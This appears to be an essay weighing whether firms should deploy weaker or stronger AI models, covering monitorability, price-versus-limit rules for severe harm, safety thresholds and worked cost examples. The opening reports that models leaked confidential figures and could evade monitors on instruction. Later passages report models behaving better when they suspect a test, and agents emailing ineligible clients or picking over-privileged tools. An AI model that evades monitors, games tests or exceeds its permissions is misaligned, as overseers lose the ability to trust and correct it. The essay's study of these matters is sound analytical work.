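Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests this was a real improvement, because Astra's answers more often acknowledged the influence the monitor was looking for. In another, both models leaked confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often only because Astra hid the figures less skilfully. Monitors that could see everything generally did worse with Astra. OpenAI also reports that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when researchers instructed it to, though they saw no evidence of it hiding reasoning inside unrelated text.

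However, OpenAI says that Astra behaves better. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra really misbehaves half as often, that could outweigh a considerable drop in monitorability. In the earlier example, a model that misbehaved half as often needed a detection rate of only 60% to match one with 80%.

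But flags count only the bad acts that a monitor catches. Suppose the old model commits 1,000 bad acts and the monitor catches 80% of them, so it raises 800 flags and misses 200 acts. The new model gets 400 flags. If the monitor still catches 80%, the new model committed 500 bad acts and the monitor missed 100. If the monitor now catches only 60%, the new model committed about 667 and the monitor missed about 267, up from 200. These detection rates are invented, and the real ones could be the same for both models, since a fall in the score for written reasoning doesn't show how many bad acts OpenAI's full monitoring system misses.

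Evidence that doesn't depend on a monitor's flags would help settle the question, and so far it is mixed. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security restrictions, but it took unsanctioned actions more often in the UK institute's simulations.

OpenAI responded by monitoring every external use of Astra that involves tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that this has a "significant compute cost". An insurer that uses Astra benefits from this monitoring without setting it up, but OpenAI can't know which payments the insurer has authorised, so the insurer still needs its own check. It can estimate d by planting known bad payments among the real ones and counting how many the check stops. If it plants 50 and the check stops 40, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. If there is one bad act per 1,000 tasks and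 each costs $100,000, the difference between the two ends of that interval is worth about $22 per task, so planting a few hundred more would probably be worth the cost.

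## Severe harm: a price or a limit?

An insurer can absorb an occasional bad payment of $100,000, so it can reasonably multiply that loss by its probability and subtract the result from a model's utility. Some harms are much larger and fall on people who had no say in the choice of model, as when a criminal uses an AI system to shut down a hospital's computers. Whoever chooses the model could still put a price on such harm and include it in the harm term, or could set a limit on it, rule out every model that exceeds the limit, and choose the best remaining model.

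### When a price and a limit agree

The two rules are

- price: minimise cost + price of harm × expected harm
- limit: minimise cost among the options whose expected harm is no greater than the limit.

Putting a price on severe harm and setting a limit on it often lead to the same choice. Suppose a firm that spends x dollars a year on checking its model's work can expect 1,000,000/x harmful incidents, so $100,000 leaves ten incidents and $200,000 leaves five. If the firm prices an incident at $40,000, the total cost of checking and incidents, x + 40,000 × 1,000,000/x, is lowest when x is $200,000. A firm that set a limit of five incidents would spend the same amount. Economists call $40,000 the shadow price of that limit.

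The first theorem in Zellinger and Thomson's paper on pricing errors and delays generalises this. Under "regularity conditions", a user who tries every possible set of prices will reach every point on the Pareto frontier. The result depends largely on these conditions, which include the assumption that each set of prices has a matching set of limits and vice versa. This assumption is reasonable when a firm can adjust a system smoothly and each extra dollar prevents less harm than the last. It can fail when a buyer is choosing from a short list of models.

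### A model that no price selects

Here are three invented models:

| Model | Cost per task | Incidents per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 cent | 10 |
| B | 6 cents | 6 |
| C | 10 cents | 1 |

All three models are on the Pareto frontier, since each cheaper model causes more incidents. Over a million tasks, B costs $50,000 more than A and prevents four incidents, so it beats A only if an incident costs more than $12,500. C costs $40,000 more than B and prevents five further incidents, so B beats C only if an incident costs less than $8,000. No price satisfies both conditions, so a buyer who puts a price on incidents should never choose B. That buyer should choose A if the price is below $10,000 per incident and C if it is above. But a buyer who wants the cheapest model with at most six incidents per million tasks will choose B.

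*ParetoChat* (2026) uses the standard term "unsupported" for options like B, which are on the frontier but are not selected by any weighted sum. *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025) notes that the number of unsupported options can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A firm that picks one of three models for each of twenty steps in a job has about 3.5 billion combinations to choose from, so weighted sums could miss many of them. The usual remedy is to minimise one quantity and put limits on the others. *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) explains that varying those limits can trace the whole frontier, including the parts that weighted sums miss.

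Zellinger and Thomson acknowledge this problem and reply that a user can send queries to two models at random. Sending half the tasks to A and half to C costs 5.5 cents per task and causes 5.5 incidents per million, which beats B on both measures. The cheapest mixture that keeps the average at six incidents per million sends five tasks in nine to A and the rest to C, and costs 5 cents per task. The buyer needs the limit to find that mixture, because at a price of exactly $10,000 per incident, A, C and every mixture of them have the same total cost, and at any other price either A or C alone is best.

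Mixing is acceptable when there are many tasks, the harms are small and only their total matters, as with errors in records that staff can correct later. It is harder to defend if the same people always get model A. A hospital that used A in one town and C in another would expose patients in the first town to ten times the risk of those in the second, and averaging across the towns would not reduce that risk. Choosing the model at random for each patient avoids this, because every patient then has the same risk, 5.5 in a million, before the model is chosen.

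Mixing also fails against an attacker who can try again. If A is the model that's easier to misuse, someone who makes five attempts has a 97% chance of reaching it at least once. A developer deciding whether to release one model can't average over many tasks. If it tossed a coin between A and C, it would have a 50% chance of breaking a limit of six.

### How little clean tests show

Putting a price on severe harm requires an estimate of the expected harm, and applying a limit requires evidence that the harm is below that limit. Ordinary testing does very little to provide either for rare disasters.

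Suppose a firm runs a model on 10,000 test tasks without a failure. If it started with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the mean failure rate under its posterior is

1 / (10,000 + 2), or about 1 in 10,000.

If each failure costs $1 billion, the expected loss is about $100,000 per task. Few tasks are worth that much, so the firm would have to reject a model with a perfect record.

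A uniform prior is hard to defend here, because before any tests it implies an average failure rate of one in two. But the answer depends almost entirely on what replaces it:

| Mean failure rate before testing | Mean after 10,000 clean runs | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (uniform prior) | 1 in 10,002 | about $100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1.01 million | about $990 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1.00001 billion | about $1 |

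The second prior is as strong as if the firm had already seen about a million clean runs, and the third as if it had seen about a billion, so the tests barely change either. A model that fails once in a million tasks would pass all 10,000 tests 99% of the time, and one that fails once in a billion would almost always pass, so passing is very weak evidence that a model has the lower failure rate.

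All of this assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does at work. A model may behave better than usual when it suspects a test, which makes clean runs weaker evidence of safety. If a model suspected a test in 9,000 of the 10,000 runs and would have behaved well in those runs however it usually behaves, only the other 1,000 are evidence of its usual behavior. With a uniform prior, the expected loss rises to about $1 million per task. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic declines to guarantee future safety partly because AI may become better able to "detect and manipulate testing".

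Setting a limit on severe harm still requires confirming that its probability is very small. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). Running an AI system 10,000 times could not confirm a rate that low.

Analysts can instead break a disaster into stages. For an attack with a biological weapon, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate experts about the stages from the first idea to the release. If there were four stages and each had a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding once the previous ones had, the whole attack would have a 1 in 100 million chance of succeeding. That condition matters because an attacker skilled enough to complete the first stage is more likely than most to complete the second, so multiplying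 the average success rates for each stage would make the risk look much too small.

It's often easier to limit the damage than to estimate its probability. If the insurer capped the loss from any single failure at $50, the expected loss would be half a cent per task, given the same 10,000 clean runs and uniform prior. The choice of prior would then hardly matter. This works for payments, but nobody can put such a cap on the damage a stranger does with a hacking tool.

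### Building caution into the utility

Someone who wants disasters to count for more than their average loss can change the utility function instead of adding a limit. With risk-averse utility, a loss ten times as large counts as more than ten times as bad. In the three-model example, suppose the numbers of incidents are certain and the firm scores each model by its cost in cents plus a tenth of the square of its number of incidents. The totals are 11 for A, 9.6 for B and 10.1 for C, so B is now the best choice because it has the lowest total. Expected utility can therefore select B, and it failed to do so earlier because the price per incident was constant.

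Some regulators are risk-averse in this sense. Koessler and colleagues describe a Dutch nuclear rule that limits the annual probability of an accident killing ten people to 1 in 100,000, and of one killing 100 people to 1 in 10 million. The limit is a hundred times lower for an accident that kills ten times as many people.

The standard objection to giving large accidents more than proportional weight is that it can lead to more deaths. For example, one technology might kill one person every year, while another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100. The second causes a tenth as many deaths on average. But if the user squares the number of deaths before averaging, the first scores 1 and the second scores 10, so the user picks the first, which kills more people on average. A death is no worse for the person who dies when others die on the same day. A large accident may do extra damage,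 for example by overwhelming hospitals, but the user can count that damage directly.

Multi-attribute utility is meant for outcomes that differ in kind, such as money, injuries and privacy. The user scores each attribute from 0 to 1, gives each a weight, and adds up the weighted scores. People find it hard to choose weights that reflect the trade-offs they intend. Suppose money has a weight of 0.7 on a scale from $0 to $1,000, and privacy a weight of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 100 leaked records. One leaked record then counts as much as $4.29. If an analyst extends the privacy scale to 1,000 records but keeps the same weights, the figure falls to 43 cents, even though the user's concern for privacy hasn't changed.

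Adding the scores also lets a large enough cost saving make up for any injury, an idea many people reject. The user can multiply the scores instead, so that a model with a safety score of 0 gets a total of 0 however cheap it is. But somebody then has to decide how much harm gives a safety score of 0, which in effect sets a limit on harm.

A different kind of caution applies when experts disagree about the probabilities. The user can calculate each option's expected utility under every expert's probabilities and choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Suppose a model earns $50 per task, a failure costs $1 billion, and two experts put the failure rate at one in a billion and one in 10,000. The model's expected profit is $49 per task under the first estimate, but its expected loss is $99,950 per task under the second, so the cautious user rejects it.

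Critics object that this rule gives the most pessimistic expert a veto, so the result depends on who counts as an expert. Averaging the two opinions avoids the veto, but the model is still worth using only if the user gives the pessimist less than about one chance in 2,000 of being right. For losses this large, ordinary expected utility is already very cautious unless the user is nearly certain that the pessimist is wrong.

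### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

AI developers mostly handle severe harm with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add safety measures before going further. One such threshold might be the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguish these from risk thresholds, such as aviation's one-in-a-billion rule, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. The EU's AI Act also uses the amount of computing that went into training a model, but Koessler and colleagues consider this such a rough guide to risk that it should only determine which models get a closer look.

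They prefer risk thresholds in principle because these apply to the harm itself, while a capability may be harmless if no malicious person can get access to the model or if society has good defences. Risk thresholds also let a developer treat different dangers consistently, and make it harder to see a risk estimate first and then decide that the risk was acceptable all along.

Estimates of AI risk are unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. A strict threshold also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that developers set risk thresholds, work out which capabilities would push the risk above them, and rely mainly on thresholds for those capabilities. Until the estimates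 improve, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

Whoever sets a risk threshold must also say what it covers. At 100 million tasks a year, a limit of one disaster per billion tasks allows one every ten years on average. If the limit applies to each model separately, a developer with ten models can impose ten times the risk. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US rocket launches, where regulators replaced limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast with a combined limit of 100 in a million.

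Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, build on this proposal. For each way of misusing an AI system, they calculate

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success,

then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year at some kind of cyberattack, 1% succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, for a total of $100 million. If AI raises the attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 1.2%, the total is $180 million, and AI is responsible for $80 million of it. The result also depends on how the developer releases the model. Restricting it to vetted users should reduce the extra harm, while publishing its parameters could increase it, because outsiders could then remove its safeguards.

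The inputs are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for the worldwide cost of cybercrime, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe their own settings for success rates and release types as illustrative. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

### What developers do in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers' safety frameworks as largely made up of "if-then commitments", which trigger a specific response when a model reaches a capability threshold. Anterola and colleagues cite a count by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Of the twelve companies' policies it covered, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

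The thresholds differ so much that the same model can cross one company's threshold but not another's. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much extra harm a model would cause, while OpenAI's depend on what the model can do. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026, though it still tests for cyberattack abilities.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches "High" until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and at "Critical" it also requires safeguards during development. The framework defines harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. But OpenAI doesn't explicitly tie the thresholds to that definition, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which gave the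 company a score of 16% for setting a risk tolerance.

OpenAI applied the framework to GPT-6 Astra. In early August 2026 it paused work and slowed the model down because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced tighter security and more monitoring of models' reasoning. The new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, which means that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model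 broadly two days later, with stronger protections.

The threshold therefore led to a delay and extra safeguards but didn't prevent the release, as OpenAI intended when it designed the threshold. A capability threshold limits what a developer may do without safeguards, so its protection depends on how strictly someone judges those safeguards, and the phrase "sufficiently minimized" leaves a lot of room for judgement.

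Anthropic has moved further from fixed limits. Its first policy, in 2023, set capability levels with safeguards for each and promised a pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed deployment only if a model was well short of the next threshold or had the required safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite turned the thresholds into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic must instead publish regular Risk Reports that explain whether it believes its models' benefits justify their risks. This is closer to a price than a limit, although Anthropic doesn't have to put the benefits or the risks in dollars.

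Anthropic's reason is that pausing alone may leave the lead to less careful rivals, making the world less safe. It still promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match the model. The argument about rivals has some force, but every developer can use it, each citing the others' carelessness as a reason to go ahead. Koessler and colleagues warn of the same danger when companies measure only the risk they add to what competitors already impose.

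Capability thresholds can also become harder to apply as models approach them. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

### Putting a price inside a limit

The best argument for limits is that they are clear and hard to argue away. A manager who wants to use a model can halve the estimated damage from a disaster, and few people will notice the change in a long calculation. Outsiders can much more easily see when a firm exceeds a published limit. Limits also protect people whose losses a firm wouldn't bear. A firm with $100 million in assets can't pay for $1 billion of damage, so a calculation based only on its own losses would count at most a tenth of the harm.

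That clarity depends on who controls the limit. Anthropic replaced its own commitments, and OpenAI began rewriting its framework as Astra neared the Critical threshold. Such changes can make the rules stricter or looser, but a company isn't firmly bound by a limit it can rewrite. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should ideally set risk thresholds, since the public bears the risk.

The case for prices is that a limit applies however much it costs to meet. Suppose the limit is six incidents per million tasks, and a new model D causes 6.1 incidents and costs $20,000. The limit excludes D, so the firm buys B, which causes six incidents and costs $60,000. It pays an extra $40,000 to avoid 0.1 incidents, or $400,000 per incident. The same money might prevent far more harm elsewhere. A limit can also be too lax. If another model caused one incident and cost $60,100, a buyer who wanted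 only the cheapest model within the limit would still choose B, saving $100 and accepting five more incidents.

Several industries both limit risk and weigh it against the cost of reducing it. Koessler and colleagues report that in British nuclear regulation, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, the usual principle is that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

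A buyer can apply the same idea to models A, B and C. A limit of six incidents excludes A. Moving from B to C costs $40,000 per million tasks and prevents five incidents, which is $8,000 per incident prevented. If an incident does $10,000 of damage, the buyer should choose C, even though B also meets the limit and is cheaper. Critics of the principle say that "grossly disproportionate" is vague. A firm can make it precise by deciding before it compares models how much it will pay to prevent an incident, for example up to three times the expected damage.

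## The case for a less capable model, premise by premise

Once a firm has ruled out the models that break its limits on severe harm, it still has to choose among the rest. Zellinger and Thomson advised taking the most powerful one, but a large enough harm term can reverse that advice. The argument for a less capable model has four premises:

1. A model's utility is the value of its successes minus its compute cost minus its harm term.
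2. In the role the firm has in mind, the weaker model has the smaller harm term.
3. The saving in compute cost and expected harm is worth more than the lost performance.
4. The estimates are good enough to act on.

If all four premises are true, the firm should use the weaker model. A weaker model could satisfy premise 3 on price alone, even with the larger harm term, but then the firm would be choosing it for its price rather than its safety.

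### An example with an agent

Suppose a firm wants an agent to settle suppliers' invoices, and each success is worth $100. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 85% |
| Cost to run | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| Tasks with a bad act | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Damage per bad act | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Chance that nobody stops it | 50% | 20% |
| Harm term | $25.00 | $4.00 |
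| Utility per task | $68.00 | $80.50 |

The small model fails three times as often and commits twice as many bad acts, yet it is worth $12.50 more per task. Each of its bad acts does less damage, and staff stop four in five of them.

The damage figures depend on what the firm lets each model do. Suppose the large model does more damage only because the firm trusts it with larger payments. If both models had the same permissions and a bad act by either one cost $50,000, the small model's harm term would rise to $20 and its utility would fall to $64.50, below the large model's $68. The small model would still have the smaller harm term, but it would save only $6.50 per task in harm and running costs and lose $10 worth of successes.

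The value of a success matters as much. With the original figures but successes worth $300 each, the large model has an expected value of $258 per task and the small one $250.50. The two are equally good when a success is worth $225, because the large model's extra ten percentage points of success are then worth the $22.50 per task that the small model saves.

### Does the utility count everything that matters?

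Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, calculate a safety score much like the harm term, multiplying the rate of violations by their average severity. But they leave it out of their overall reliability measure because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They instead treat safety as a constraint that good results elsewhere can't offset. A firm that has already applied its limits on severe harm has largely met this objection to averaging.

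For ordinary harm, subtracting the expected damage is reasonable if the firm counts damage to customers and strangers as well as to itself. The firm also has to count the staff time each model takes. If the checker earns more than $18 an hour, a model that costs 50 cents to run but needs ten minutes of checking is more expensive than one that costs $2 and needs five.

### Does the weaker model do less harm?

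The tests of cheating and hijacking described earlier gave no general reason to expect less misbehaviour from a weaker model. Rabanser and colleagues found that more capable models often behave better. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, partly on simulated customer-service work such as issuing refunds and changing bookings. A language model then checked the records for violations, such as failing to verify a customer's identity. The most capable model from each developer complied best. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. This helps explain the result, because a model that is better at arithmetic should make fewer such mistakes.

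These results are weak evidence about rare or very harmful acts. Each model did 26 customer-service tasks five times, so a model that misbehaved once in 1,000 tasks would probably not have done so in the test. A high-severity violation counted only four times as much as a low-severity one, whereas an agent's worst mistake could easily do a thousand times as much harm as a minor one. Several of the small models were also among the oldest, so age may explain some of their results.

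*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports a case in which smaller models did less harm. Agents had to share a resource with limited capacity, without knowing what the others would do. Groups of larger models overloaded it 72.5% of the time and groups of smaller ones 53.8%. The paper attributes the risk partly to agents reasoning alike, since they then tend to go ahead at the same moment. It recommends repeating the comparison under fully matched conditions, and suggests that a simple random rule may work better than either size of model. For example, if ten agents each tossed a coin to decide whether to use a resource with room for five, they would overload it about 38% of the time.

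A weaker model has a more dependable advantage if it can't do the worst damage. An agent that can't write a working attack on a bank's network won't break into one, whatever its instructions or training. A weaker model may also be easier to monitor, although this can mean incurring the monitorability tax. These advantages have to outweigh any extra blunders.

### Is the lost performance worth less than the saving?

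A much cheaper model can perform almost as well as an expensive one. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tested models' plans for changing a company. The plans from OpenAI's Sol had an average "decision value" of 6.5% and cost $2.47 per run, while Astra's averaged 6.8% and cost $14.00. Anthropic's Fable cost the most, at $14.37 per run, but ranked fourth.

Whether Sol is the better buy depends on how much money the plan affects. If the decision value is a percentage of that money, the 0.3-point gap is worth the $11.53 difference in price when the plan affects about $3,800. Above that, Astra is worth the extra money, provided that such a small gap is real and not due to chance.

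The firm also has to decide how to measure performance. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, running each task 20 times. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt, and GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth. On cost per task solved in all 20 attempts, GPT-5.4 ranked first, Astra second and Sol third. A firm that runs the same payroll job every month may care more about the second measure. A ten-point gap in success rate can grow much larger when every run has to succeed. In the invoice example, if attempts were independent, a model with a 95% success rate would succeed 20 times in a row 36% of the time, and one with an 85% success rate only 4% of the time.

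### Are the estimates good enough?

Running costs are the easiest part to estimate. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) needed only a small pilot on one task to plan the cost of a full experiment.

The harm term is much less certain. In the original invoice example, the small model would still win if it committed bad acts four times as often as the firm estimated. But if the large model's true rate were 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the two models would tie. Suppose the firm tests the large model on 10,000 tasks and finds ten bad acts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, so even a test this large can barely distinguish a clear win for the small model from a tie. Halving the damage per act, or the chance that nobody stops it, would also produce a tie, and both are harder to measure than the rate. For rarer disasters, a test that finds none is even less help in choosing between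 the models.

The firm has to choose a model even if its estimates are poor, because keeping the large model is also a choice that depends on them. If it has to decide today, it should use the best figures it has. If it can wait, premise 4 becomes a claim about the value of information, namely that no further test is worth its price.

### A filter for other systems' output

The argument is weakest when the model's job is to catch harm. A filter screens what other systems write or propose to do and blocks what it flags as harmful. It can do little damage except by missing harmful items, so better detection directly reduces the harm term. Suppose one item in 1,000 would do $10,000 of damage. A filter that catches 80% of harmful items leaves an expected loss of $2 per item, and one that catches 95% leaves 50 cents. If both block the same number of harmless items, the firm should pay up to $1.50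 more per item for the better filter.

That assumes the more expensive filter catches items that the cheaper one misses. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested a similar assumption for models that grade work against a list of criteria. It compared two cheap "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models from their developers' faster, cheaper ranges. The decision models choose from a fixed set of answers and give a probability for each, without writing any text. The comparison used 5,003 judgments that people had also made, about essays, chatbot replies and other texts.

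The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much, yet each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most six of 27 comparisons. Rao and Callison-Burch then checked the three language models' answers on 84 of Jev's most confident errors. The language models had given the same wrong answer in 96% of cases, compared with about 50% expected if their errors had been independent of Jev's. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and about 48%.

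Shared errors limit what a cascade can achieve. Suppose two filters each miss 20% of harmful items. If their misses were independent, 4% of harmful items would get past both. If the second filter repeated 96% of the first one's misses, 19.2% would get past both. When Rao and Callison-Burch simulated cascades from a decision model to a language model, the cascades were at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. More expensive language models didn't help much. On most sets of judgments, though, a cascade could match the best language model for less than half its cost.

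Some of these shared errors may not be errors, because the human graders disagreed with each other about most of the items that Jev confidently got wrong. Grading essays also differs from detecting harm, and Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test the strongest language models. A firm choosing a filter should collect harmful items that the cheaper one missed and see how many the more expensive one catches. If it catches hardly any, the firm may as well buy the cheaper one and spend the difference on a different kind of check.

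### An adviser whose answers people check

When a person checks each answer before anyone uses it, the number of errors that get through depends on the person as well as the model. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a sensible person would spend checking. Let q be the share of answers with an error, κ (kappa) the average time it takes to find an error that is there, R the time to repair it, and c the cost, in minutes, of an error that gets through. In Lijo's main model, the best checking time is

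κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R),

and the checker should not check at all if q is below q†. With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, q† is 0.85%.

The surprising consequence is that, above q†, a better model doesn't reduce the errors that get through. A person who knows the model's error rate checks a better model for less time, just enough to leave the same 0.85%. Here are two invented advisers, using Lijo's other figures:

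| Adviser | Answers with an error | Checking and repair | Errors that get through | Total cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, properly checked | 10% | 13.3 min | 0.85% | 18.3 min |
| Stronger, properly checked | 2% | 4.4 min | 0.85% | 9.5 min |
| Stronger, not checked | 2% | none | 2% | 12.0 min |

With proper checking, the two advisers have the same harm term, so safety is no reason to choose the weaker one. The weaker adviser also takes almost nine more minutes of staff time per answer, which will usually cost more than it saves on compute.

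The last row is for a person who trusts the stronger adviser too much. More errors get through than with the weaker adviser, but less time is lost overall. If each error wasted 2,000 minutes, however, the unchecked strong adviser would use up 40 minutes per answer, and the properly checked weak one about 24. A weaker adviser can therefore be the safer and better choice if people check it carefully and would not check a stronger one. Lijo calculates that, with the original figures, a firm would have to audit 352 drafts without finding an error before it could be 95% confident that checking was no longer worthwhile.

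Lijo also tested the effect of misplaced trust, using an AI reviewer rather than people. The reviewer checked short briefs containing figures from company filings. When told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate.

The evidence on whether people rely too readily on a machine's output is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that evidence of this tendency, called automation bias, has accumulated. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Showing them the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17 points when the AI was right, but made no significant difference when it was wrong. On these questions,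 people who saw a wrong answer adopted it more often than not. By contrast, people in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its errors.

A firm worried about over-trust can also change what its staff see. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared ways of helping people check facts. Showing them only the evidence the AI had found, without its verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not measurably lower it when the AI was wrong. This keeps the stronger model's ability to find evidence, which the firm would lose by switching to a weaker one.

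### An agent with its own permissions

An agent's mistakes take effect without anyone approving them. Rabanser and colleagues observe that a system that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable when it acts on its own. A weaker model has the best chance of being safer when it is used as an agent, but the firm can also reduce the damage by restricting the agent's permissions.

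In the invoice example, suppose the firm keeps the large model but caps the payments it can make, so that a bad act costs $10,000 instead of $50,000. The model's harm term falls from $25 to $5 and its utility rises to $88, compared with $80.50 for the small model. Even if the cap lowered the large model's success rate by up to seven points, the firm would still do better to keep the large model.

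Security agencies also put permissions first. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, states that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk". It advises against giving agents broad access and recommends using them only for low-risk tasks. After the Financial Times linked a brief interruption to an Amazon cloud service with an AI tool, Amazon blamed badly set access controls. It then made a colleague's review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon had an interest in clearing its AI, but requiring review would make sense whether the AI or the access controls were at fault.

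Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, measured how much such settings can matter. In a simulation, an agent at a small Hong Kong asset management firm had to email quarterly results to clients, but only 14 of its 415 contacts were eligible. A manager then sent six messages complaining that the agent had reached too few people, but never told it to break a rule. The agent emailed ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs when its instructions described its job vaguely, in four when they stated who was eligible, and in none when it had simple controls, including a restricted search tool and a check before each email.

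Voroshilov concludes that choosing a safer model matters far less than how a firm sets it up. The experiment can't show that, because nearly all the runs used one model and only two used another. Voroshilov also sells advice on AI governance and designed the controls the experiment tested. The experiment does show that one model can have very different rates of bad acts in different set-ups, so a firm can't rely on an estimate from someone else's set-up.

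Software also has to enforce the restrictions. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents commonly choose more powerful tools than they need, especially after a weaker tool fails temporarily, and that instructions to avoid this help only a little. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested labelling each tool with its level of access. The labels cut premature use of powerful tools by half to two-thirds in the larger models, but most models still used those tools once the ordinary ones had failed.

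Permissions can't remove every reason for choosing a weaker model. Some jobs need broad access, people make mistakes when they set restrictions, and a payment limit doesn't prevent misuse by strangers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats removing dangerous capabilities and limiting an agent's influence on the world as separate measures, and a firm can use both. The firm should usually set permissions first, because they determine how much harm is left for the choice of model to prevent. With damage at $10,000 for both models in the example, the small model would be better only if a success were worth less than $25.

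### Safer models and wider use

A firm that switches to a safer model may use it more or watch it less closely. Economists call this risk compensation. In 1975, Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The size of the effect is still disputed.

Suppose the firm runs the large model on 1,000 invoices a month, for an expected harm of $25,000. It then switches to the small model and, reassured by the lower risk per invoice, runs it on 10,000. The expected harm per invoice falls from $25 to $4, but the monthly total rises to $40,000. The switch reduces total harm only if the firm processes fewer than 6,250 invoices a month.

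If each extra invoice is worth $80.50 after subtracting the harm, the firm should welcome more use. More use becomes a problem if other people bear the harm, if the firm overestimates how safe the model is, or if the extra work is riskier than the original work.

Increased use should offset safety gains most where fear of harm is what limits use. Few people would fly if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the earliest ones did, so making them safer at first led to more flights and more crashes. Once most people who wanted to fly were doing so, further improvements mainly reduced the number of accidents. Similarly, a firm that already uses AI on every invoice has little room to increase its use, so it should keep most of the benefit of a safer model.

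Making mistakes easy to undo can have a similar effect. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that if a system can cheaply reverse an agent's errors, developers have less reason to prevent them, particularly when someone else pays for the reversals. The paper proposes recording each reversal against the agent that caused it. It doesn't measure the effect, but the firm can guard against it by fixing the agent's volume of work and permissions before switching models, and reviewing any increase separately.

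### What if rivals use the stronger model?

A firm worried about its own agent's bad acts can still have reason to choose a weaker model when competitors use the stronger one, because their choice doesn't change how many wrong payments the firm's agent makes.

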